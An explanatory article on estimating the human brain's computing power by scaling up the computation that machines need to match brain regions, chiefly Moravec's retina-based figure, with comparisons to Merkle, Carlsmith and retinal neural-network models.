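# Estimating the Human Brain's Computing Power from Regions Whose Work Machines Can Match

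## What is a functional estimate of the brain's computing power?

A functional estimate of the human brain's computing power starts from a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do. The estimator measures how much computing the machine needs for that job, estimates what fraction of the brain does it, and scales the machine's figure up to the whole brain. The result is given in arithmetic steps per second. Roboticists and computer scientists have made such estimates since the 1980s, mostly to judge how powerful a computer would have to be to do what a human brain does, given suitable programs.

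In an invented example, a program recognises spoken words as accurately as a person does, at the speed people talk, using ten billion arithmetic steps per second. Suppose that recognising words takes up one per cent of the person's brain. If replacing each other one per cent would take about as many steps, replacing the whole brain would take a hundred times ten billion, or one trillion, steps per second.

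Real cases usually need a correction, because the machine does the job less well than the brain does. With the correction, the sum is:

whole-brain FLOP/s = machine FLOP/s × g ÷ s

FLOP/s stands for floating-point operations per second, the usual measure of how fast a computer does arithmetic. The task share, s, is the fraction of the whole brain's capacity used for the matched task, which the machine and the brain supposedly both perform. The performance multiplier, g, is how many times more computing the machine would need to equal the brain fully on that task. Suppose the program above fails on strong accents, and handling them would take twenty times the computing. Then g is 20 and the estimate rises to 20 trillion FLOP/s. If word recognition also used a tenth of one per cent of the brain's capacity instead of one per cent, the estimate would rise to 200 trillion. An error in either g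 or s changes the estimate by the same factor.

That matters because g and s are often guesses. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), does this calculation for an image-recognition network with values of g from 10 to 1,000. His shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), calls the chosen values of g and s "very made-up".

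Some estimates start from a whole region of the brain instead of a single task. If a machine does everything the region does, and equally well, then g is 1. The task share, s, is then the region's size divided by the brain's, so dividing by s is the same as multiplying by a scaling factor. This factor is how many times larger the brain is than the region, by mass, neuron count or some other measure. The best-known estimate of this kind comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. His *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) put the retina at a billion instructions per second and the brain at 100,000 times the retina's size, which gives 100 trillion instructions per second for the brain.

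Both versions assume that equal shares of the brain account for about the same amount of computing, wherever in the brain they lie. Measuring the machine provides no evidence about whether this is true.

### FLOP/s and MIPS

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, as digits and an exponent. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. A network that uses 10 billion FLOP to label one picture runs at 100 billion FLOP/s if it labels ten pictures every second. The V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) FLOP/s.

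Moravec used an older unit, MIPS, or million instructions per second. An instruction is a single command to a processor, such as adding two numbers, comparing them, fetching a number from memory or jumping to another part of the program. Moravec's figure for the brain, 100 million MIPS, is 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Carlsmith converts this to FLOP per second by counting one calculation as roughly one FLOP.

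The conversion between instructions and FLOP can only be rough, because some programs mostly fetch and compare, with hardly any floating-point arithmetic, while some chips perform many FLOP on a single instruction. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote a study of whole-brain emulation, made a related objection in the discussion that Robin Hanson (1998) opened in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. He said that a machine's MIPS rating depends heavily on the test program and the processor's design. Moravec replied that the ratings came from standard suites of test programs, which exercise memory as well as arithmetic and usually agree to within a factor of two. Sandberg had already granted that the choice of unit would matter less because estimates of the brain would be good only to the nearest power of ten. That seems right, since published estimates differ by factors of thousands, and very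 little of that comes from mixing up instructions and FLOP.

### The parts of the brain

Neurons are the brain's signalling cells, and a human brain has about 86 billion of them. A neuron receives signals mainly through branching extensions called dendrites. When its voltage crosses a threshold, it sends a brief electrical pulse, a spike, down a long fibre called the axon.

A synapse is the junction where one neuron's axon meets another cell, usually at a dendrite. A spike arriving there can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and their strengths change with experience.

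The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results out through about a million neurons called retinal ganglion cells. The axons of these cells form the optic nerve. Their signals pass through a relay deep in the brain to the visual cortex, the areas of the brain's outer layer that process sight. The first and largest of these areas is V1. The cerebellum, at the back and base of the brain, helps coordinate movement. It contains most of the brain's neurons but takes up only a small part of the brain's volume.

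### Why not count synapses?

The more common way to estimate the brain's computing power is to count synapses, multiply by how often signals cross them, and assign some number of operations to each crossing, without considering what each region does. In a typical example, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, multiplied 10¹⁵ synapses by about ten impulses a second to get 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second.

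That number is hard to convert into a measure of computer performance. Merkle thought that neither MIPS nor FLOP/s quite suited the brain, and it is unclear whether a synapse operation is equivalent to one addition, ten, or a thousand. If a synapse only adds a fixed weight to the next cell's voltage, one FLOP per operation might be enough. More would be needed if the dendrites do calculations of their own, or if the slow chemistry of learning has to be modelled separately. Carlsmith assumes between 1 and 100 FLOP per synapse operation and, with allowances for the neurons themselves, arrives at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Narrowing that range would require establishing which of a neuron's many processes matter to what the brain does.

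Neuroscientists are a long way from settling this. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions. Carlsmith also cites an experiment by Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017), who applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of a human-designed microprocessor, every part of which they could observe and alter. Their analyses found interesting patterns in the data but did not meaningfully describe how the chip processes information.

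The main attraction of a functional estimate is that it doesn't require understanding how the brain's cells work. If a program does what the retina does, we can measure the computing power it uses in operations per second, which is the unit people want.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls trying, in the early 1970s, to count the brain's switching operations and compare them with switching in computer circuits. That gave about a trillion operations per second. In the mid-1980s, Moravec made a more careful estimate, starting from the known function of the retina and the computer-vision steps that roughly correspond to it. Replying to Sandberg in Hanson's exchange, Moravec prefers the later approach because "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". A circuit's layout can make a huge difference to how much useful computing comes from a given number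 of switching events.

To make a functional estimate, the estimator has to know what the region does. Carlsmith reports that for most circuits outside the outlying sensory and motor systems, neuroscientists do not know what high-level task the circuit performs. This is presumably why functional estimates cluster around seeing and hearing, where people have some idea of the task and machines can do a version of it. Estimators therefore have the least information about the parts of the brain that people most want to know about, such as those involved in planning and reasoning.

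### Enough, least and equivalent

People who ask how much computing power the brain has may want to know an amount that is enough to do what the brain does, the least amount that would be enough, or the amount "equivalent" to the brain.

Carlsmith uses a comparison with bridges to distinguish how much computing power is enough, how much is the minimum, and how much is equivalent to the brain. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river, where an old bridge already stands, and wonders how many bricks it will take. If the old bridge is brick, counting its bricks gives a number that is certainly enough, say 100,000. The count doesn't establish the minimum, because a cleverer design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is steel, it still makes sense to work out how many bricks would do the work of that much steel. But the question of how many bricks are *equivalent* to the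 steel bridge has no answer until the person asking specifies what the two should have in common.

A functional estimate is most reliable as a figure for how much computing power is enough to do one region's job. A machine that does the region's job shows that its own computing power is enough for that job. For the whole brain, the figure is an inference, because the machine does the job of only a small part and the rest of the figure comes from multiplication.

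The least computing power that would suffice is harder to establish. Moravec's chart of animals and machines rates each by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic its behaviour, but the calculation behind the chart does not establish that minimum. Moravec knew of robot-vision programs that could detect an edge or a movement in about 100 instructions, and did not show that no program could do it in 50. The gap between what those programs used and the true minimum may have been modest, though, because computers of the period were so slow that, by Moravec's account, the best vision programs on the smallest machines were hand-crafted to waste almost nothing. We can't presume the same of programs written for fast modern hardware.

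Evidence from the brain would bear more directly on the minimum if the brain wasted little. Paul Christiano, an adviser on Carlsmith's project, expected that for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith mentions this suggestion but does not investigate it.

How powerful a computer must be to be "equivalent" to a brain depends heavily on the definition. Moravec estimates that a computer of 100 million MIPS could imitate a human being, but that a human being working through a computer's instructions one at a time could imitate a computer of less than a millionth of one MIPS. The two figures differ by a factor of at least 10¹⁴, and each is a fair reading of "as powerful as". Carlsmith finds further readings in common use. Some people mean the computing needed to do the brain's tasks by any method, some mean the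 computing needed to do them in a brain-like way, and others mean the computing that the first successful machines will in fact use. Carlsmith aims only to find a budget that is big enough in principle, and functional estimates make most sense when read the same way.

### Running a finished system

All these figures are for running a finished system. They exclude the computing used to create it, which is far larger for a modern neural network. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

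Whether the omission matters depends on the question. Moravec pointed out in 1998 that robots, unlike animals, need not each learn from scratch. A factory could train one system on a computer perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that fits in a robot, then copy the result into every robot it sold. K. Eric Drexler similarly argues in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that one training run can serve any number of copies, so even if training takes a lot of computation, it is still significant that using the system takes little. For forecasting when the first such system will appear, however, training may be the larger obstacle. The computation needed to run the system is still relevant to that forecast, because training a network involves running it many times. Open Philanthropy commissioned its brain estimate partly to help with such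 forecasts.

The estimates also assume that someone has written or trained the right software. A computer with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s can't do any of the brain's tasks without a suitable program, and a functional estimate doesn't measure how hard such programs would be to make.

Functional estimates also assume that the machine has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its arithmetic units busy. In practice, memory and data transfer are often tighter limits than arithmetic speed. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of the human brain, the synaptic strengths alone would have filled 10,000 terabytes, more than the available computers could hold, so the program regenerated the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith calculates that if each of the brain's synapses stores about one byte, holding them all would take between 3,000 and 30,000 V100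 processors, although a single V100 supplies the 10¹⁴ operations per second that Moravec thought sufficient for the whole brain.

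## How did Hans Moravec get from the retina to the whole brain?

Hans Moravec wrote robot-vision programs at Stanford in the 1970s and later at Carnegie Mellon University. Much of that work involved getting a computer to find edges and movement in camera images. The retina also finds edges and movement, so Moravec could estimate its computing power by counting the instructions his programs needed for similar operations. He then multiplied that estimate by the size of the brain relative to the retina to get a figure for the whole brain.

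### What the retina does

Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, describes the retina as about 100 million neurons of five kinds. Light-sensitive cells respond to the image the lens projects onto them and feed bipolar cells, which are narrow, and horizontal cells, which spread sideways over a wider area. Amacrine cells make further sideways connections, and ganglion cells send the result down the optic nerve.

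A typical ganglion cell responds to the difference between the light at the centre of its small patch of the image and the light in the ring around that centre. The two cancel out under even light, but when an edge crosses the patch, the cell's firing changes. Other ganglion cells respond to changes in light from one moment to the next, which picks up movement. Moravec counts one detection, of an edge or a movement, for each of the million ganglion cells each time the retina processes an image.

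A vision program does something similar when it subtracts the average brightness of the surrounding pixels from each pixel's brightness. Most of the instructions fetch the neighbouring values and add them up.

### The 1998 calculation

The sum in Moravec's 1998 paper runs as follows:

- One image: 1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions = 100 million instructions.
- The retina: 100 million instructions × 10 images per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
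- The brain: 1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The million detections match the million fibres of the optic nerve. The 100,000 is the brain's volume, 1,500 cubic centimetres, divided by the retina's.

The figure of 100 instructions comes from Moravec's experience with robot vision, and we can check it against a timing in an early essay, *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976). The essay reports that a tightly hand-coded program took at least 10 seconds to subtract the local average across a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. The program ran on a PDP-10, the usual computer in AI laboratories at the time, which executed roughly a million instructions per second. It therefore used about 10 million instructions for 65,536 pixels, or about 150 per pixel, so 100 is a fair round number for an efficient program of the period.

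Later versions of the estimate vary the number of instructions per detection a little. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) puts it at "a few hundred". At 300, the retina would need 3,000 MIPS and the brain about 300 million MIPS, but the article still gives "over 1,000" and "almost 100 million". A 2008 version, quoted on a Foresight Institute page, gives "at least 100" instructions per detection. A factor of three is small compared with the spread of published estimates for the whole brain.

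The figure of ten images per second comes from human perception. Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy traces it to Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), which gives ten per second as roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate images. Moravec acknowledges on the same page that people can still detect flicker at up to about 50 flashes per second, so some signals from the retina must follow changes faster than ten per second. If every detection had to run at 50 per second, the retina would need 5,000 MIPS and the brain 5 × 10¹⁴ instructions per second. In the 1976 essay, Moravec attributed the detection of fast flicker to "special operators" in the eye, but he did not add any computation for them.

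The last step, from retina to brain, has by far the weakest support. In the 2000 article, Moravec calls it a "risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". The 2008 version uses weights instead of volumes. It divides the brain's 1,500 grams by the 0.02 grams of processing circuitry in the retina to get 75,000, which Moravec rounds up to 100,000. Other estimators dispute both the retina's size and scaling by volume or weight instead of neuron count.

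Moravec had already conceded, in the exchange that Hanson opened, that the retina is untypical, and said he would use another structure if he knew of convincing computational analogues for it. He thought his estimate could be too high or too low, but didn't quantify either error. It could be too high because vision matters a great deal to survival and the retina has to be thin and transparent, so evolution may have packed more computing into each cubic millimetre of retina than into ordinary brain tissue. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so evolution may have been free to find better designs there, which would make the estimate too low.

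Moravec had a better answer for Paul Hughes, another commentator in the exchange. Hughes thought that microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, might also process information, and argued that the estimate would then have to rise at least a hundredfold. Moravec replied that he had started from the whole retina as a working unit, so his estimate already covered every mechanism that contributes to its output, unless the retina delivers results that nobody yet suspects. That answer holds for the retina, but the estimate could still be too low if a mechanism matters elsewhere in the brain and not in the eye. The estimate also leaves out some of the retina's own work, because it counts only edge and motion detection, and Carlsmith points out that neuroscientists have catalogued several other retinal computations.

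### How much computing per neuron?

Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second comes to 1,000 per neuron, using his round number of 100 billion neurons in the brain. He thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His estimate is for very efficient programs that reproduce the combined work of a group of about a thousand neurons without representing each cell.

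In the online magazine Edge in 2000, Moravec added that emulating the brain neuron by neuron would take more computing power, "maybe a lot". It would also make the programming easier, because someone with good models of neurons and a wiring diagram could simply run the network. Using less computing power means finding an efficient algorithm for the function of each group of neurons. So the 10¹⁴ figure assumes that such algorithms exist for the whole brain and that somebody finds them, as programmers had for edge detection.

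Moravec's estimate of a billion instructions per second for the retina's 100 million neurons works out to only 10 per neuron. His whole-brain estimate gives the average neuron a hundred times as much because, by his volumes and neuron counts, it takes up a hundred times as much room. The comparison with robot vision supports the retina figure, but the further factor of a hundred comes from his decision to scale by volume.

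### Three estimates in thirty years

Moravec twice raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold. The table follows his 2004 account, and its multipliers are calculated from his totals.

| Period | Basis | Whole brain, operations per second | When he expected the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Switching events in neurons | 10¹² | In about ten years, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
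| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* | Retina × 10,000 | 10¹³ | In a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | Retina × 100,000 | 10¹⁴ | In a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

In his 1976 essay, Moravec assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second. This gave 40 trillion bits per second. By a similar measure, a PDP-10 handled at most about ten million bits per second, and Moravec rounded the gap to a factor of a million. A million such machines, each running about a million instructions per second, would together run about 10¹² instructions per second, the number he remembered in 2004.

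The essay also contains a vision-based estimate, about ten years earlier than the 2004 account suggests. Moravec took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons needed for one simple operation, such as finding edges. At ten images per second, the visual system would then apply 10,000 such operations per second to million-pixel images. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one operation, so matching human vision would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec cut this to 100,000, reasoning that a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

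*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), a revised version of the essay, presents the factor of a million as "derived in two different ways". But one calculation covers vision and the other the whole nervous system, so if they agreed, vision would take up the entire brain. With the later cut included, vision comes to about a tenth of the total, which is more believable but is hardly a second derivation of the same number.

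John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's advisor at Stanford, was unconvinced. In his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), he doubted that existing AI ideas were sure to produce human-level intelligence even on computers a billion times as powerful. He also thought that the computers of the day could reach it with good enough programs. His sharpest comment used Moravec's own arithmetic. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each come to 160,000 seconds, so a PDP-10 should need less than two days to process one large picture as fully as the human visual system does. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so if speed was all that was missing, he should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision in slow motion.

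No such demonstration existed, so something besides speed was missing. Part of it was memory, since a single image could fill the memory of a one-MIPS computer. But programs were missing too. Moravec had in effect already replied to that in the essay, where he argued that more computing power would let researchers test competing methods and improve programs faster. This is a reasonable argument for faster computers, but it doesn't help establish how much computing a finished program would need.

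### What did *Mind Children* say?

*Mind Children* put the estimate at 10¹³ operations per second in 1988, though later writers have sometimes attributed the 10¹⁴ figure to it. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec cites the book for ten trillion operations per second, or ten thousand times the power of a Cray-2 supercomputer, and the book itself forecasts a computer of "10 teraops", which is the same number. A note in Carlsmith's report credits the book with the sentence that the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which would imply 10¹⁴, but that sentence comes from the 1998 paper.

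A difference of units may have added to the confusion. In the AI newsgroup post *Building a brain, revisited*, Nagle (1990) took the book to mean that a human-equivalent robot would need 10¹⁴ *bits* per second. Nagle converted this to about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s, counting 64 bits per floating-point operation, and priced a suitable machine at $32 million.

It is less clear how Moravec chose the multiplier in 1988. In 2004 he said he had used the ratio of neurons, but the brain's 100 billion neurons are only 1,000 times the retina's 100 million, which would give a total of 10¹² operations per second. His figure of 10¹³ requires a multiplier of 10,000, which is halfway on a logarithmic scale between the ratio of neurons and the ratio of volumes. Moravec notes in the book that the retina's neurons are smaller and more tightly packed than average, so the 10,000 looks like a compromise between the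 two ratios. In the 1990s he switched to the volume ratio alone, which raised his estimate for the brain even though his estimate for the retina stayed at a billion operations per second.

### Merkle's version

In the 1989 article that put the brain at 10¹⁶ synapse operations per second, Merkle also made an estimate from the retina. He assumed that a ganglion cell's comparison of centre and surround takes about 100 additions and that the cell repeats it about 100 times per second:

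- The retina: 1,000,000 ganglion cells × 100 additions × 100 per second = 10¹⁰ additions per second.
- The brain: 10¹⁰ × between 100 and 10,000 = 10¹² to 10¹⁴ additions per second.

Merkle's estimate of the retina's computation is ten times Moravec's because he allowed 100 repetitions per second instead of ten. He multiplied it by the ratio of neurons in the brain to neurons in the retina. He gave a range for this ratio because the textbook figures he used put the brain at anywhere from 10¹⁰ to 10¹² neurons. With the more recent count of 86 billion, the ratio is about 860 and the estimate for the whole brain is close to 10¹³.

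Merkle found that his range agreed well with Moravec's estimate. But agreement is easy when a range spans a factor of a hundred, and the two men did not work independently. They used essentially the same method with different inputs. Merkle cites *Mind Children* as the fuller treatment and thanks Moravec for answering questions. Merkle's figures for the ganglion cell came from Tom Binford, a computer-vision researcher whom Moravec had thanked in the 1976 essay.

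### The chess check

Moravec also used chess to support the 10¹⁴ figure. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a close match. The machine had 256 specialised chess chips and examined 200 million positions per second. According to Moravec, chess programs on ordinary computers averaged about 16,000 instructions per position. An ordinary computer would have needed 200 million × 16,000, or 3.2 trillion, instructions per second to keep up. He rounded this to 3 million MIPS, about one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, so he took the near-equal match as evidence for the retina-based figure.

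Nobody had measured what fraction of Kasparov's brainpower was effective at chess. The match can at most show that this fraction, multiplied by the brain's total power, is about 3 million MIPS. The brain would have about 10 million MIPS if the fraction were one-third, and about 10 billion if it were one three-thousandth. Moravec gives no reason for choosing one-thirtieth except that it seems plausible, and it happens to make the result match his estimate from the retina.

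His other figures suggest how uncertain the fraction is. He rates people below a millionth of one MIPS at step-by-step calculation, which puts the fraction for that task under one part in 10¹⁴. Chess presumably falls between arithmetic and seeing, but that range is enormous. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, adds that "hardly anyone else" could apply their brain to chess as efficiently as Kasparov, so the fraction must differ a good deal even between people with brains of about the same size.

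The match doesn't give a secure minimum either. Since the fraction can't be more than one, the brain would have to have at least 3 million MIPS if playing at Kasparov's level required as much computing as Deep Blue used. But Deep Blue reached that level by examining vast numbers of positions, and Kasparov plainly did not play that way. So the chess result is compatible with 10¹⁴ but doesn't make it noticeably more likely than 10¹³ or 10¹⁵.

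### From housefly to human

Moravec used the same conversion to rank animals alongside computers. At 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, a housefly's 100,000 neurons are equivalent to 100 MIPS, about the power of the computer that steered Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving vehicle. In his 2000 article, Moravec extended the ranking and paired its lower levels with robots of the time.

| Computing power, MIPS | Animal | Robot |
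|---|---|---|
| 10 | Middling insect or tiniest fish | Corridor-mapping robots of the early 1990s |
| 1,000 | Guppy | Robots of 2000 that built detailed 3D maps |
| 5,000 | Lizard | General-purpose robots, "perhaps by 2010" |
| 100,000 | Mouse | A second generation, able to learn from reward and punishment |
| 5 million | Monkey | A third generation, able to rehearse tasks in simulation |
| 100 million | Human | Robots with human-scale brainpower |

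The estimates for individual animals are approximate. The same article assigns 50,000 MIPS to a rat's gram of brain tissue, which would rank the rat below the mouse even though the mouse has the smaller brain.

The ranking's value as evidence depends on whether the robots behaved like the animals on their rungs, and Moravec thought they did. Commercial robots with 10 MIPS could follow a few hand-picked landmarks but got lost when someone moved a bar code. He compared them to ants that can be trapped on a looped scent trail and moths that mistake a streetlight for the moon. The comparison is suggestive, but nobody gave the robots and the animals the same test. A housefly also flies, lands on ceilings and finds food, none of which Navlab could do. Moravec also knew how powerful each robot's computer was before he chose an animal to match it.

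### The forecast dates

Moravec wanted the estimate mainly to predict when robots might think as well as people. In 1976 he expected that within ten years a million dollars would buy enough computing power to match a human. By the end of the 1970s, according to his 2004 account, he thought a suitable supercomputer was about 20 years away, and only if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did. *Mind Children* moved the date to before 2010 for a $10 million supercomputer and 2030 for a $1,000 personal computer. In the 1998 paper, he expected home computers to have enough power before 2030.

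The last two forecasts give nearly the same date for the home computer, even though Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power grew tenfold between them. Computers had started to improve faster, and the power available at a given price doubled every year in the 1990s instead of every 18 months. At that rate, a tenfold error in the estimate moves the date by little more than three years. A rough estimate was therefore good enough for forecasting the date, as long as computers kept improving at that pace.

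Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. In 2004, as he noted at the time, Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that exceeded 10 trillion operations per second and cost about six million dollars. The supercomputer forecast in *Mind Children* had come true years early. In 2020 the V100 already supplied 10¹⁴ operations per second, though at ten times the $1,000 he had forecast for about 2030. His dates for robots were less accurate. *The Universal Robot* predicted that robots would have the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, learn like a small mammal by 2020, be as smart as monkeys by 2030 and reason like people by 2040. In 2010 nobody could yet buy the lizard-like robot, as big as a person and programmable for almost any simple chore, that Moravec had hoped for by then.

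## How much computing does it take to reproduce what the retina sends to the brain?

Moravec's billion calculations per second pay for two jobs, finding edges and finding movement. The retina does a good deal more. Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving lists four other computations, which it takes from a 2010 review by the neuroscientists Tim Gollisch and Markus Meister:

- **Anticipating motion.** The eye's light-sensitive cells are slow, so the ganglion cells' response to a moving object ought to trail behind the object's image. Some ganglion cells fire near the leading edge instead.
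- **Signalling a missing stimulus.** When a regular series of flashes stops, some cells respond to the flash that failed to come.
- **Adapting to light.** Daylight and darkness differ by about nine orders of magnitude, but a neuron's firing covers only about two, so the retina has to keep adjusting its sensitivity.
- **Suppression during eye movements.** When the eye jumps from one point to another, the image sweeps across the retina too violently to be useful, and the retina can damp its output for those tens of milliseconds.

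Meister (2025), in *The Standard Model of the Retina*, adds several more. Some ganglion cells respond to motion in one direction but not the opposite one. Others fire when an object moves differently from its background, or respond more strongly to an approaching surface than to a receding one. Researchers are still adding to the list. *Nonlinear spatial integration allows the retina to detect the sign of defocus* (2025) reports that the retina's output can indicate whether an image is focused in front of the retina or behind it.

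A programmer would not need a separate program for each item. Meister argues that one simple circuit, with different settings, accounts for nearly all of them. In its basic form:

ganglion cell response = w₁N(B₁) + w₂N(B₂) + w₃N(B₃) + …

Each B is the signal in one bipolar cell, which filters the light that has recently fallen on its small patch of the image. Each w is the strength of that cell's connection to the ganglion cell. The function N passes positive signals and blocks negative ones.

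Nearly all the interesting behaviour depends on N. If a fine pattern shifts inside the ganglion cell's patch while the total light stays the same, some bipolar signals rise and others fall by the same amount, so a plain sum would be zero. Because N blocks the falls, the ganglion cell receives only the rises, and it fires. Changing the filters and weights, and sometimes adding inhibition from amacrine cells, produces the other computations. Including the functions Moravec omitted would therefore probably not increase the computing required in proportion to their number, because most of them need the same kind of arithmetic he had already counted, with different weights for different cells.

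### Networks trained on recorded cells

Researchers can also estimate the computing needed to reproduce the retina's output without listing its functions. An experimenter shows images to a piece of living retina, records the ganglion cells' spikes, and trains a neural network to predict them. If the predictions are good, the network covers whatever the cells were computing for those images, including functions nobody has identified. Carlsmith estimated how much computing two such networks require.

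Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, to predict the responses of salamander ganglion cells. Salamander retina stays healthy for a long time in a dish, and according to *What the salamander eye has been telling the vision scientist's brain*, principles first found there have often held in other animals. The network's input is the previous 0.4 seconds of a natural scene at 50 by 50 pixels, and its output is each cell's firing rate in steps of 10 milliseconds. Its predictions had a correlation of more than 0.7 with the recorded responses. The retina's own responses to repeated showings of the same scene had a correlation of about 0.8, so there was little room for improvement on those scenes.

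In *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, Batty, Merel and colleagues (2017) used a recurrent network, which carries its internal state forward from one time step to the next. They again used natural images, and trained the network on the responses of parasol cells, a common type of ganglion cell in primates. According to Carlsmith, it captured about 80 per cent of the explainable variance, the part of a cell's response that recurs when the same images are shown again.

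More recent scores are no higher. D'Agostino, Zenkel and colleagues (2026), in *The openretina Project*, ran networks of a common design on recordings from mice, salamanders and marmosets. On films, the networks captured between 45 and 71 per cent of the explainable variance. The recordings differ in too many ways to conclude that models have got worse since 2017. But the best networks still miss a substantial part of what the retina sends, so any estimate of the computing required that is based on them is only for approximating the retina's output.

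### The cost per ganglion cell

Stephen Baccus, one of Maheswaranathan's co-authors, supplied a layer-by-layer count, which appears in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Stephen Baccus* (2020). For each 10-millisecond step:

- Layer 1 applies 8 filters at 36 × 36 positions. Each filter covers 15 × 15 pixels and 40 time steps, and the layer uses 187 million FLOP.
- Layer 2 applies 8 filters at 26 × 26 positions. Each covers 11 × 11 positions in all 8 of layer 1's outputs, and the layer uses 10.5 million FLOP.
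- Layer 3 takes one weighted sum of layer 2's outputs for each ganglion cell, at 10,816 FLOP per cell.

That comes to 197 million FLOP per step for a single cell, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. A second cell that covers the same patch of image can reuse the first two layers, so it adds only about a million FLOP/s. The computation per cell therefore falls steeply as more cells share the network.

| Ganglion cells sharing the network | Total FLOP/s | FLOP/s per cell |
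|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.97 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 (a typical experiment has 5 to 15) | 1.97 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁹ |
| 676 (one per position in layer 2) | 2.04 × 10¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 2,500 (one per input pixel) | 2.24 × 10¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁶ |

Carlsmith takes the last row, rounds it to 10⁷, and multiplies by a million ganglion cells to get 10¹³ FLOP/s for the retina. He admits he has no clear idea how many cells should share a network, and the estimate depends heavily on that number. It would rise to 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with ten cells per network. Even with unlimited sharing it would fall only to about 10¹², because each cell adds a million FLOP/s in layer 3.

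The recurrent network has two layers of 50 units. Each unit in the first layer takes about 1,000 inputs, most of them from a patch of 31 × 31 pixels, and each unit in the second takes 100. The network therefore performs about 55,000 multiplications and as many additions, or roughly 10⁵ FLOP, per 0.83-millisecond time step. At 1,200 steps per second, it runs at about 10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith was unsure how the computation would scale with the number of cells and allowed one whole network per cell, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina. That estimate is probably too high for a network of this design, because Batty and colleagues' networks share features across neurons, as the convolutional one does.

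### Why do the networks cost so much more than Moravec's programs?

The two totals are 10,000 and 100,000 times Moravec's figure. By Carlsmith's method of counting, both networks use about 100,000 FLOP per cell per time step, where Moravec allowed 100 calculations. That accounts for a factor of about 1,000 in each case. The rest comes from the number of steps per second, which is 100 for the convolutional network and 1,200 for the recurrent one, compared with Moravec's ten.

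A network that predicts spikes needs short steps because it has to match the timing and strength of one particular cell's firing, including its quirks, while an edge detector only has to report, by any method, that an edge is there. A much smaller network can do an easier task. The defocus study used a two-layer network with four filters shared by all the cells, but it worked from still photographs and predicted only how many spikes each cell would fire over 300 milliseconds. Responses to films are harder to predict, and *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), a review, concludes that networks seem to need at least three layers to predict responses to scenes that change over time.

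Nobody designed these networks to minimize computation, either. Each first-layer filter in the salamander network has 9,000 weights (15 × 15 × 40), and the network applies all of them at every step. D'Agostino and colleagues' software instead builds each filter from a spatial part and a temporal part. With such filters, a program can apply the 225 spatial weights once to each new frame, store the result, and combine the last 40 results, which takes 265 multiplications instead of 9,000. In the salamander network, this would cut the first layer's computation about 34-fold and the computation per cell, with 2,500 cells sharing the network, about fivefold. It might also reduce accuracy somewhat, because not every filter can be split exactly into a spatial part and a temporal part.

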